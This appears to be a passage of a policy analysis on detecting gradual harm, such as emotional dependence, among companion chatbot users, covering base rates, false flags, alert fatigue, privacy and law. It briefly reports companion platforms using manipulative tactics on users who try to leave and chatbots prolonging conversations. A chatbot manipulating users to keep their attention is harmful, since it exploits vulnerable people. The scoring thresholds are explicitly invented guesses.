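Therapists seem to need help predicting which clients will get worse. In a comparison that Lambert describes, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted which of 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began. The therapists knew that about 8% usually do. Forty clients deteriorated, but the therapists named only three clients in total and were right about one. An algorithm using the clients' answers to the OQ-45 questionnaire predicted 36 of the 40, a sensitivity of 90%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other 510 clients the algorithm wrongly flagged. The comparison also favoured the algorithm, because OQ-45 scores defined deterioration and the therapists could not see them.

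Better detection has led to fairly small benefits. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) summarises the available meta-analyses. The largest, with 58 studies, found that feedback improved symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, and by 0.17 among patients not on track. For patients not on track, estimates were higher, from 0.35 to 0.49, when their therapists also received tools for solving the problem. In most studies, the questionnaire that produced the feedback also measured the outcome, so some patients may have learned to answer it more favourably.

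*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the stronger trials, with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in England's National Health Service. All the therapists could see graphs of their patients' scores. A randomly chosen half also saw expected curves and got a red signal when a patient rose above a range meant to contain 80% of similar patients. About one ordinary patient in ten would exceed such a range at any given session, so signals would be frequent. But these therapists also had a day of training, and the response to a signal was mild: they were to discuss it with the patient, take the case to their supervisor and make a plan.

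Among patients not on track, those whose therapists got signals finished about 1 point lower on a 27-point depression scale. That difference is small, since one person's score must change by 6 points to count as a reliable change. The odds of reliable deterioration were 1.73 times as high without the signals, while the odds of reliable improvement did not differ significantly. The main benefit was probably that fewer patients got much worse, which is also the goal of a companion AI monitor.

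The trial tested signals, training and supervision together, so it can't show that signals alone would have worked. De Jong and colleagues cite research in which signals alone didn't work. That research suggests that an alert can demoralise therapists who don't know how to respond. Some studies of severely ill patients found signs of harm.

### Gambling accounts

Chatbot companies, like online casinos, earn money from the behaviour they are supposed to watch for, a problem that has no equivalent in psychotherapy.

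All gambling operators in Britain must have systems to identify customers who may be coming to harm and must interact with those customers, according to GREO, a gambling research organisation. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) sets out what the regulator expects of online operators, and the current version took effect in October 2023. In its consultation on the rules, the Commission proposed specific requirements for signs of vulnerability and time spent gambling, with requirements for unaffordable gambling to follow later. It also proposed that operators act promptly, match the action to the sign, and automate part of the response when a sign is strong. Operators would have to evaluate both the effect on each customer and the effectiveness of the whole approach.

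Chatbot services could copy the two levels of evaluation, checking whether each user does better after a message and whether the messages work overall, because the two results may differ. The duty to automate also makes sense where staff might hesitate to restrain a profitable customer.

But rules like these don't show that an operator's software finds the right people, or that contacting them helps. An operator could message everyone who plays after midnight and report thousands of interactions without anyone gambling less. Gambling accounts also record a harm directly, since the operator knows exactly how much each customer has lost. Chat records have no equivalent. A chatbot service knows how long Hanne talked, but talking may have done her good.

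### A score for Hanne

The following score applies these ideas to companion AI. Its points and thresholds are unvalidated guesses, and no service should use them as they stand.

| Signal | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week, compared with her baseline | Less than double | At least double | At least triple |
| Sessions a week after midnight, above baseline | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
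| Days a week with low mood or hopelessness, above baseline | 0 | 1–2 | 3 or more |
| Requests a week for a decision or a script, above baseline | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| Her answer: sees people less than before | No | Yes | – |
| Her answer: tried to cut down and failed | No | – | Yes |
| Her answer: lost something specific, such as time at work | No | – | Yes |

The software calculates the total every four weeks. The first four signals come from usage records and text, and each scores points only for a level reached in at least three of those four weeks, so one bad week adds nothing. The total includes only the higher score from the first two signals, because a run of sleepless nights would raise both. The last three signals are answers to questions about the past two months, which the service asks only when the scores from the first four add up to 2 points.

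| Total | Response, in addition to those above it |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The chatbot changes its reply style |
| 2–3 | The service asks the three questions |
| 4–6 | The user gets a summary of their usage |
| 7–8 | The service offers human help |
| 9 or more | A trained person reviews the case |

If the values in Hanne's weekly table are typical of the weeks around them, and she answers honestly, her points are:

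| | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 16 | Week 20 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, higher of the two signals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests for a decision or a script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees people less | Not asked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tried to cut down and failed | Not asked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Specific loss | Not asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

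In week 12, the service would first ask Hanne how she is doing, four weeks before her loneliness scores show the start of a harm event. It would offer human help in week 20, and someone would review her case in week 24, when she has begun to arrive late for work.

A student who triples his sessions and asks for a dozen scripts while finishing a dissertation gets 4 points. He receives a usage summary, answers no to all three questions, and stays at 4. The records can contribute at most 6 points, so nobody reaches human review through heavy use alone. But someone who ignores the questions can't reach it either, and people who are withdrawing from others may well ignore them. The usage summary should therefore tell everyone where to find human help.

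Small changes to the weights can change the response. If requests for scripts and a failed attempt to cut down added at most 1 point each, Hanne's total in week 20 would be 6, and she would get a usage summary instead of an offer of help.

At the lowest level, a changed reply style could mean that the chatbot mentions Hanne's friends when they are relevant, asks for her own draft before writing to her sister for her, and no longer prolongs a conversation that is ending. Even this change can do harm, so the chatbot should keep the same personality, because some companion users are hurt when a chatbot drops its expected role.

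The questions are probably fairly safe. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* analysed a randomised trial in which some people received automatic feedback after an online depression test. Six months later, depression had worsened in 4.1% of those who got standard feedback, 5.1% of those who got tailored feedback and 6.8% of those who got none. But the estimates were imprecise. At one month, the rate was 5.7% after standard feedback and 2.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real.

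A usage summary might show Hanne how many sessions she has each week, when they start, and how both compare with the spring. She has just tried to stop and failed, so a chart alone could make her feel worse, just as an alert without guidance can demoralise a therapist. The summary should also offer her an action, such as blocking the chatbot after midnight.

Human help could be a counsellor, a helpline, or assistance in contacting someone she chooses. She should be able to decline it and keep using the chatbot. For the review, a trained staff member would check whether the detectors were wrong about her and decide whether to send her a personal message. The reviewer would know much less about her than a therapist who sees her every week, so the service should tell her about the review and let her correct mistakes.

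Some other features of NEWS2 carry over well. A suicidal statement should prompt an immediate response whatever the user's total, like a single measurement that scores 3 in NEWS2. The service should offer human help to any user who asks for it, whatever their score. It could recalculate totals above 3 every week and reduce its level of response after two lower totals in a row. Manipulative replies by the chatbot shouldn't add to a user's total, because the company can fix those itself.

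The score leaves out the monthly loneliness questionnaire so that it can still be used as an independent check on the score. Overlap is harder to avoid for dependence, because two of Hanne's answers are the same facts that would define a dependence event. A team would therefore need clinical interviews to find out whether the score detects dependence.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's systems respond mainly to acute danger. The company's safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology or cyber safety, but it doesn't mention dependence.

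OpenAI measured its reported gains across several conversations on tests designed to be difficult. Within a single long conversation, the related training improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting figures, so readers can't tell how often the model responded safely after training. If the 39% gain for suicide and self-harm across conversations is relative, the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%.

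In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false statement in a note can affect several later conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a response that reaches beyond the chat. It is optional and works as follows:

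1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no chat details.

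Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can already receive alerts about acute distress. ChatGPT also still suggests breaks after extended use.

Trusted Contact can't help people who have nobody to nominate, and they may be most at risk from a companion that replaces human contact. But its order of steps would suit slow harm too. The user is told first, a person checks the software's assessment, and the contact is told very little. Users would have to consent to these alerts separately, because someone like Hanne might want her sister to hear about a suicidal crisis but not about how often she talks to a chatbot at night.

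## How many flags will be wrong, and what that costs

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Suppose a monitor checks one million users once, with a sensitivity of 40%, like the Madrid relapse detector, and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Share of users coming to harm | Number coming to harm | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
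| 0.15% | 1,500 | 600 | 49,925 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% |
| 10.5% | 105,000 | 42,000 | 44,750 | 48% |

The first row uses OpenAI's 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users who show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The last row uses the share of donated companion transcripts in which annotators found a harm. Most users are unaffected in all three rows, so the number of wrong flags hardly changes, but correct flags rise seventyfold. So the same monitor could be reasonable on an app where harm is common and nearly useless on a general assistant.

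In the first row, staff would open 84 cases for each correct flag, so 98.8% of flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.06%, or about one in 1,700 unaffected users, while sensitivity stayed the same.

### Where the 0.15% comes from

OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs of unhealthy attachment in a conversation, had outside experts review its definitions, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic showed those signs. It calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

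The announcement gives no error rates for the detection, and these matter a great deal at such a low frequency. If OpenAI's method found 80% of attached users and wrongly marked one in 1,000 of the others, the true share would be 0.06%. If it found half of them and wrongly marked nobody, the true share would be 0.3%. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating the chatbot's responses, not deciding which users were attached.

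Newer figures still don't show what share of users are harmed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) has no new estimate. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment, in which a user's identity is bound up with the chatbot, in more than one in 10,000 Claude conversations from December 2025, and severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. But these are shares of conversations, not of users, and a vulnerable user may have troubles unrelated to the chatbot. In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases of the patterns they studied became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, so this is weak evidence that an estimate from 2025 is now too low.

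A company could measure the share itself by sending questionnaires to a random sample of users. With 10,000 people and a true share of 0.15%, it should find about 15 real cases. But even under the two-measurement rule, which produces one false harm event per 200 unchanged people, measurement error would add about 50 false cases. The questionnaire has the same problem as the monitor, so the company would need clinicians to interview everyone whose answers suggested harm.

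OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in October 2026, according to *OpenAI*, a Polish news item from Press.pl. At that scale, even 0.15% of users is 1.8 million people, and a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 60 million.

### Checking the same people every week

A monitor of slow harm checks each user repeatedly, so the chance of a false flag grows over time. If it has a 5% false-positive rate each week and the weeks are independent, 93% of unaffected users will be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). To flag only 5% of them in a year, the weekly rate would have to be about 0.1%.

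A user's flags aren't independent from week to week. If the same night nurses and language learners set off the monitor every time, it would wrongly flag only 5% of unaffected users in a year, but it would flag each of them 52 times. A mixture of repeated and chance flags is more likely. If the monitor flags the same 2.5% of unaffected users every week because of how they live, and the other wrong flags are due to chance, about 75% of all unaffected users get at least one flag in a year. A buyer should therefore ask what share of unaffected users get flagged at least once a year, and how many flags go to the same people.

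For a detector that runs daily, the workload from false alarms depends on the average run length, which is the average time between false alarms for one user. If that average is 370 days, a million users would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 450 hours of work a day.

For a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, the approximation that Bourazas gives implies that raising the threshold *h* from 4.095 to about 7.35 would lengthen the average run before a false alarm from 370 days to 10,000. False alarms would fall to about 100 a day. Ignoring noise, the detector would catch a sudden rise of one standard deviation on day 15 instead of day 9, and a drift of 0.01 a day on day 88 instead of day 79. For harm that builds up over months, removing 96% of the false alarms is worth a nine-day delay.

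However, this calculation covers only false alarms caused by random variation. Someone who starts a new job and doubles their chatbot use really has changed, and a higher threshold will often flag them a few days later instead. A service needs different information to recognize that such a flag is wrong.

### What a second check gains

Suppose everyone the monitor flags gets a second check with a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 5%, and errors independent of the monitor's. The table starts with the 1,500 harmed users in a million and adds a third check with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as the second.

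| After | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 600 | 49,925 | 1.2% |
| Second check | 480 | 2,496 | 16% |
| Third check | 384 | 125 | 75% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a flag is right by the check's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at about 1 to 666. The first check multiplies them by 8 and the second by 16, bringing them to about 1 to 5.

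The second check misses a fifth of the true cases that the first found. Together, the two checks find 480 of the 1,500 people coming to harm, a sensitivity of 32%. If the second check is a set of questions and only half of the flagged people answer, the number of cases found falls to 240.

The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A language model that reads the same late-night chats as the monitor may make more of the same mistakes. If the second check let through half of the wrong flags instead of 5%, it would raise the positive predictive value only from 1.2% to 1.9%. So the second check should use new information, preferably from the user.

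### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have already had trouble with an alert for sepsis, a rare reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-records software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers in Michigan later tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

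The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. Similarly, a companion monitor trained on users who had contacted customer support about their dependence could learn to find people who had already asked for help.

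The number of alerts also depended on events outside the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the alerts may have been right. Nurses at the University of Michigan still complained of too many alerts, and the university switched them off in April 2020. A chatbot service could have a similar surge in flags during a lockdown, when users really would be more isolated.

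Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It was clearly better than the first, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When both versions were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new one developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. But staff would still get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Similarly, a threshold that works for one chatbot may well fail for another.

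Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much repeated scoring affects a model's measured accuracy. They ran the second version of the model silently on 31,951 hospital stays, without adjusting it to local patients. The positive predictive value was 14.5% when counted by patient, or six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% when counted by prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off too early to count as warnings.

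Muting repeated alerts would reduce false flags, but it can also suppress correct ones. When Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which muted the later, correctly timed alerts. Similarly, if staff dismissed a flag for Hanne in week 12 as ordinary grief and muted her alerts for six months, they would get no alert when she tried to stop in week 20 and failed. A safer rule would mute repeats at the same level but let through any flag at a higher one.

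### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive too many useless alerts may stop acting on the useful ones, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient.

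The number of patients clinicians saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six new reminders also did not decline over the following months, although it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* instead describes the problem as a habit of dismissing alerts that grows over time. If habit is the cause, a builder might help by redesigning the alert, but if useless and repeated alerts are the cause, the service has to send fewer of them. The comparison by Ancker and colleagues favours the second explanation, although six reminders are few and clinicians with many alerts may differ from the rest in other ways.

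A high dismissal rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert. If 98.8% of flags are wrong, reviewers should dismiss nearly all of them, but they may also dismiss the correct ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 found mainly negative effects. In some, nurses ignored alarms that could have indicated real deterioration, or switched them off.

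Avoiding alert fatigue can mean accepting more missed cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention. The team chose a threshold for the replacement that was meant to prevent this, and its sensitivity was 76%, just below the target of 80%. That seems a good trade, because an alert doesn't help staff catch any cases if they ignore it.

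### What a wrong flag does to the user

Hospital staff bear much of the burden of a false alarm, but with companion AI, more of it falls on the user, who may notice that the chatbot has started treating them as a problem.

In September 2025 OpenAI began to switch some emotional conversations to a more cautious model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied message by message. Even so, many paying users were furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, partly because they couldn't turn it off. Complaints on Reddit show that some adults find even a mild automatic response insulting, though not how many people minded.

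A flag can also take away support that someone values. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a chatbot suddenly refuses to continue and recites a helpline number, a distressed person may feel rejected and end up with no support. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, was frustrated at repeatedly being told to call a helpline and went to sleep without calling. Since this person was in a crisis, the problem was the response, not a wrong flag. Going to sleep may also have been better than what they might otherwise have done.

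Larger changes to a companion can hurt more. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users reported loss and betrayal when an update abruptly changed Replika's behaviour. Fortune (2025) describes ChatGPT users who complained of lost friendships and romances when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI partly restored the old model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*. These changes affected everyone, but a monitor that altered the companion's personality for flagged users would do the same thing to people one at a time, without a large group of fellow users to complain with them.

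Users may also learn which words trigger a response and avoid them. No study cited here has measured this, but it is plausible because some teenagers already hide their chatbot use from their families. Concealment would also make the monitor less effective, because the people with the most to hide would stop producing the signals it detects.

Other wrongly flagged users may leave for a product with fewer safeguards. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), some companion users said they might switch platforms if theirs harmed them, especially if they could take their conversation history or their companion's description with them. They were not talking about wrong flags, and those most attached to one platform were less inclined to switch. When users do leave, they disappear from the monitor's records, and the company could mistake the drop in flags for success.

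### What a missed case costs

At a sensitivity of 40%, the monitor misses 900 of the 1,500 people coming to harm. For someone like Hanne, a missed case means more months without her friends and perhaps a lost job. If the company has told users that it watches for this kind of trouble, she may also wrongly take the absence of a flag as a sign that she is fine.

The worst outcome is death. Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

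However, missing someone does only as much harm as a correct flag would have prevented. If a chatbot's response to a correct flag lowers distress as little as the intervention in the British psychotherapy trial did on average, better detection will help little, while every wrong flag will still do some harm.

### Matching the threshold to the response

A response is worth making if it does more good for people coming to harm than damage to the rest. If one right use outweighs *N* wrong ones, the response is worth making when the chance that a user is coming to harm is at least 1 / (*N* + 1). The values of *N* below are invented, and other people would choose different ones.

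| Response | Wrong uses that one right use outweighs | Lowest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A few questions in the app | 100 | 1% |
| A summary of the user's own usage | 20 | 5% |
| An offer of human help | 10 | 9% |
| A staff member reads the case | 2 | 33% |
| A message to a relative | 0.5 | 67% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, a user flagged by the first check has a 1.2% chance of being harmed, which justifies only asking the questions. The answers can serve as the second check. If they also indicate harm, the chance rises to 16%, which is enough to justify a usage summary and an offer of help. Only a third check would justify letting a stranger read Hanne's conversations or telling her sister. An intrusive response therefore needs several independent checks, even though each one misses some real cases.

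When someone is in acute danger, one message that might prevent a suicide could outweigh many sent by mistake. Even so, OpenAI has people review each case before its Trusted Contact feature alerts anyone else, and it acknowledges that a notice may still misrepresent what the person is going through.

The threshold should apply to each user's own chance of harm, because an average can hide many useless flags. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring of the 50,525 flags include 400 of the 600 correct ones. The chance of harm is then 8% in that group and only 0.4% among the other flagged users. Asking questions would be justified only for the first group, although the average of 1.2% seems to justify asking everyone flagged.

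Somebody also has to choose *N*, and a company's interests differ from its users'. A company that fears lawsuits will tend to flag too many people, while one that fears losing subscribers will tend to flag too few. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* suspected that platforms design safeguards more for appearances or legal protection than for users' well-being. A company could address that suspicion by asking users, including people who have had an experience like Hanne's six months, how many wrong questions or messages they would accept for one that helped.

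## What monitoring costs in privacy, and what the law requires

Monitoring reduces privacy even for users it never flags. To detect in week 12 that Hanne's habits have changed, the service needs a record of what she did in week 1, when there was no reason to worry about her. It therefore has to keep records on everyone.

Those records can be small. For each signal, an EWMA needs only the baseline mean, the baseline standard deviation and the latest value of the moving average. Ten signals make 30 numbers per user, and the software could delete each day's figures after using them to update those numbers. Other parts of the system need more data. A reviewer can't check a flag without reading some conversations, and Hanne can't dispute one if the company has deleted the evidence. When the company replaces a classifier, it needs old text to recalculate her baseline, unless it runs both versions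 side by side for a few weeks and corrects for the difference.

The score is more sensitive than any of the messages behind it. Hanne told the chatbot about her partner, her low mood and her sister in separate conversations over several months. She never wrote that she was losing control of her life, and she may not believe it, but a score of 10 implies it. The score is also easier to misuse. Finding unhappy users in raw text means searching millions of conversations, whereas anyone with access to the scores can sort them in a second. Hanne also doesn't know what the software inferred from her messages.

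### Who else might see or use the score

Thieves could use monitoring records for extortion. In 2020 an extortionist with stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, threatened to publish individual patients' therapy notes unless they paid. A criminal who stole a list of chatbot users with their scores would know whom to target first.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case that didn't involve those users. OpenAI had to keep preserving new ones until September. A parent's monitoring score could similarly become evidence in a custody case, even though it was meant only to trigger a few questions.

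Some disclosures of users' conversations are deliberate. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that human reviewers may alert the police to an imminent threat to others, but that the company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. With teenagers, the question is usually whether to tell a parent. Doing so may save a life, but it may also expose a teenager whose main trouble is with that parent.

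The company's own sales staff are a less obvious risk. They could use a list of users who have tried to quit and failed to target people who will probably respond to a well-timed message or a discount. Shi and colleagues note that companion platforms already use manipulative tactics on users who try to leave. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after American regulators accused it of sharing customers' health information with advertisers. A company that builds a monitor should at least keep the scores away from anyone who sets prices, sends notifications or trains the chatbot to hold people's attention.

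Finally, people who know that software is assessing their mood may stop telling the chatbot how they feel, which would do the most harm to those who have nobody else to confide in.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched a tool called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the tweets of people they followed. When it found a phrase from its list, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. By the next day it was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014). Nobody had asked the owners of those accounts for permission or told them about the monitoring. Samaritans recalls fears that people would censor their tweets and that bullies could use the alerts. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, closed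 it for good in March 2015 and deleted the data.

Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, disagreed in a December 2014 letter, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). Radar stored a count of flags against each person's identifier. The regulator also thought that an email from a respected charity would carry more weight than the tweet alone. Media reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and the regulator questioned whether such a system could treat people fairly. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, though it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage.

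A monitor with a positive predictive value of 1.2% would do worse than Radar's reported 4%. So a high share of wrong flags can be a legal problem as well as a burden on staff.

Facebook's system lasted much longer. The company began testing software to detect suicidal posts in the United States in March 2017 and extended it to most of the world that November. The software scored posts, and trained reviewers looked at the worrying ones. They could send the user advice or contact local emergency services. A year later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. That number doesn't measure how many of them were in danger, how many visits were unwelcome or how many people the software missed.

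Facebook left out the European Union, where the law restricts profiling people from sensitive data. In November 2020 it introduced a limited version there. Because of privacy concerns, this version could automatically hide or remove posts about self-harm but did not refer them to human reviewers. A companion AI monitor should instead refer cases to reviewers and not act automatically, since a reviewer is most likely to notice that Hanne is writing a novel.

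### Designs that keep less

Several designs reduce these risks, and each gives up something different.

| Design | What it still allows | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the user's device | Personal trends over months, with private questions and summaries | Review by staff, and easy testing |
| Short notes that expire | Responses to acute danger across several conversations | Comparison with an old baseline |
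| Population statistics | Finding a product change that affects many users | Help for any particular user |
| Differential privacy | The same statistics, with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about one person | Precision, especially for rare harms |
| A dashboard only the user sees | A chance for users to notice a change themselves | Reaching people who don't look |

A reader commenting on Information Rights and Wrongs' *So farewell then #samaritansradar…* (2014) suggested that Radar could have scanned tweets on the subscriber's own phone. That would have kept the data away from the charity, but the people whose tweets it scanned still wouldn't have known. Companion AI avoids this problem because the phone's owner is also the person being monitored. Hanne's phone could store her 30 numbers and show her the questions. The company's servers would still process her messages, since most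 chatbots run there, but they wouldn't hold her score. If she also used the chatbot on a laptop, the two devices would have to share encrypted counts, or each would record only part of her use.

When notes expire, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, monitors can compare a user only with a moving baseline, which can hide slow harm. It would be better to delete the text quickly and keep the baseline's mean and standard deviation for longer.

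Population statistics can show, without identifying anyone, that late-night use rose after an update. Averages can hide a few badly affected users, so the company should count how many users have tripled their sessions. That count still requires a computer to compare each user's current use with their past use.

Differential privacy adds random noise to such counts. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With an ε of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. A true count of 1,500 might come out as 1,497 or 1,504, which is accurate enough. But the same noise would hide whether Hanne had a flag, so the method can't be used to help individual users.

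The company must still hold the raw records to calculate that count. To avoid this, each phone can add the noise before sending anything, but the result is much less accurate. With an ε of 1, each phone sends the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. Even with a million users, the estimated share then has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the company couldn't reliably tell a true share of 0.15% from zero. Repeating the count also weakens the protection. By the simplest calculation, 52 weekly counts at an ε of 0.5 add up to an ε of 26, which guarantees almost no privacy.

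A private dashboard is the least intrusive way to reach an individual user. It could show Hanne that half her sessions now start after midnight and let her decide what to do about it. It should need a separate password, because a controlling partner might want to look at it. Checking only the chatbot's replies would also avoid scoring users, but it would miss Hanne's case entirely.

### What users accept

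Little direct evidence exists on which of these designs companion AI users would accept. In focus groups about detecting depression on Twitter (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016), people were generally more comfortable with statistics about a population than with software that singled out individuals. Radar's critics objected above all to secrecy and to alerts that went to other people. But ChatGPT users also resented being switched to a more cautious model, even though no one else needed to know about the switch.

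Users' behaviour is a better guide than their stated opinions to whether they would accept monitoring, but the closest example comes from a research study. About a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed donated their chats. Agreeing to monitoring is a different decision, and a user might prefer software that keeps a few counts to a researcher who reads everything. Still, a company that expects nearly everyone to opt in to text analysis is probably too optimistic.

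### American laws on detection and memory

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which can include general assistants. Its detection duties, set out in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), concern only suicide and self-harm, so operators are not required to look for dependence or for trends over time. They must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made, without personal information. They must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, although Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

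A second Californian law, SB 1119, replaces the parts of SB 243 that applied only to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is named after Adam Raine. Most of its duties start in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a chatbot that children may use, they must assess risks that include severe psychological harm, which could well cover dependence. An April version of the bill explicitly called for measures to prevent isolation, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026).

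If a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports only a duty to alert parents, but Eichen and Leong's more detailed account says the operator can do either. The law also requires persistent conversational memory to be off by default for children. This clearly applies to a chatbot that recalls what a child said last month. It may also apply to a separate count of sessions, so a builder should get legal advice before assuming that it doesn't.

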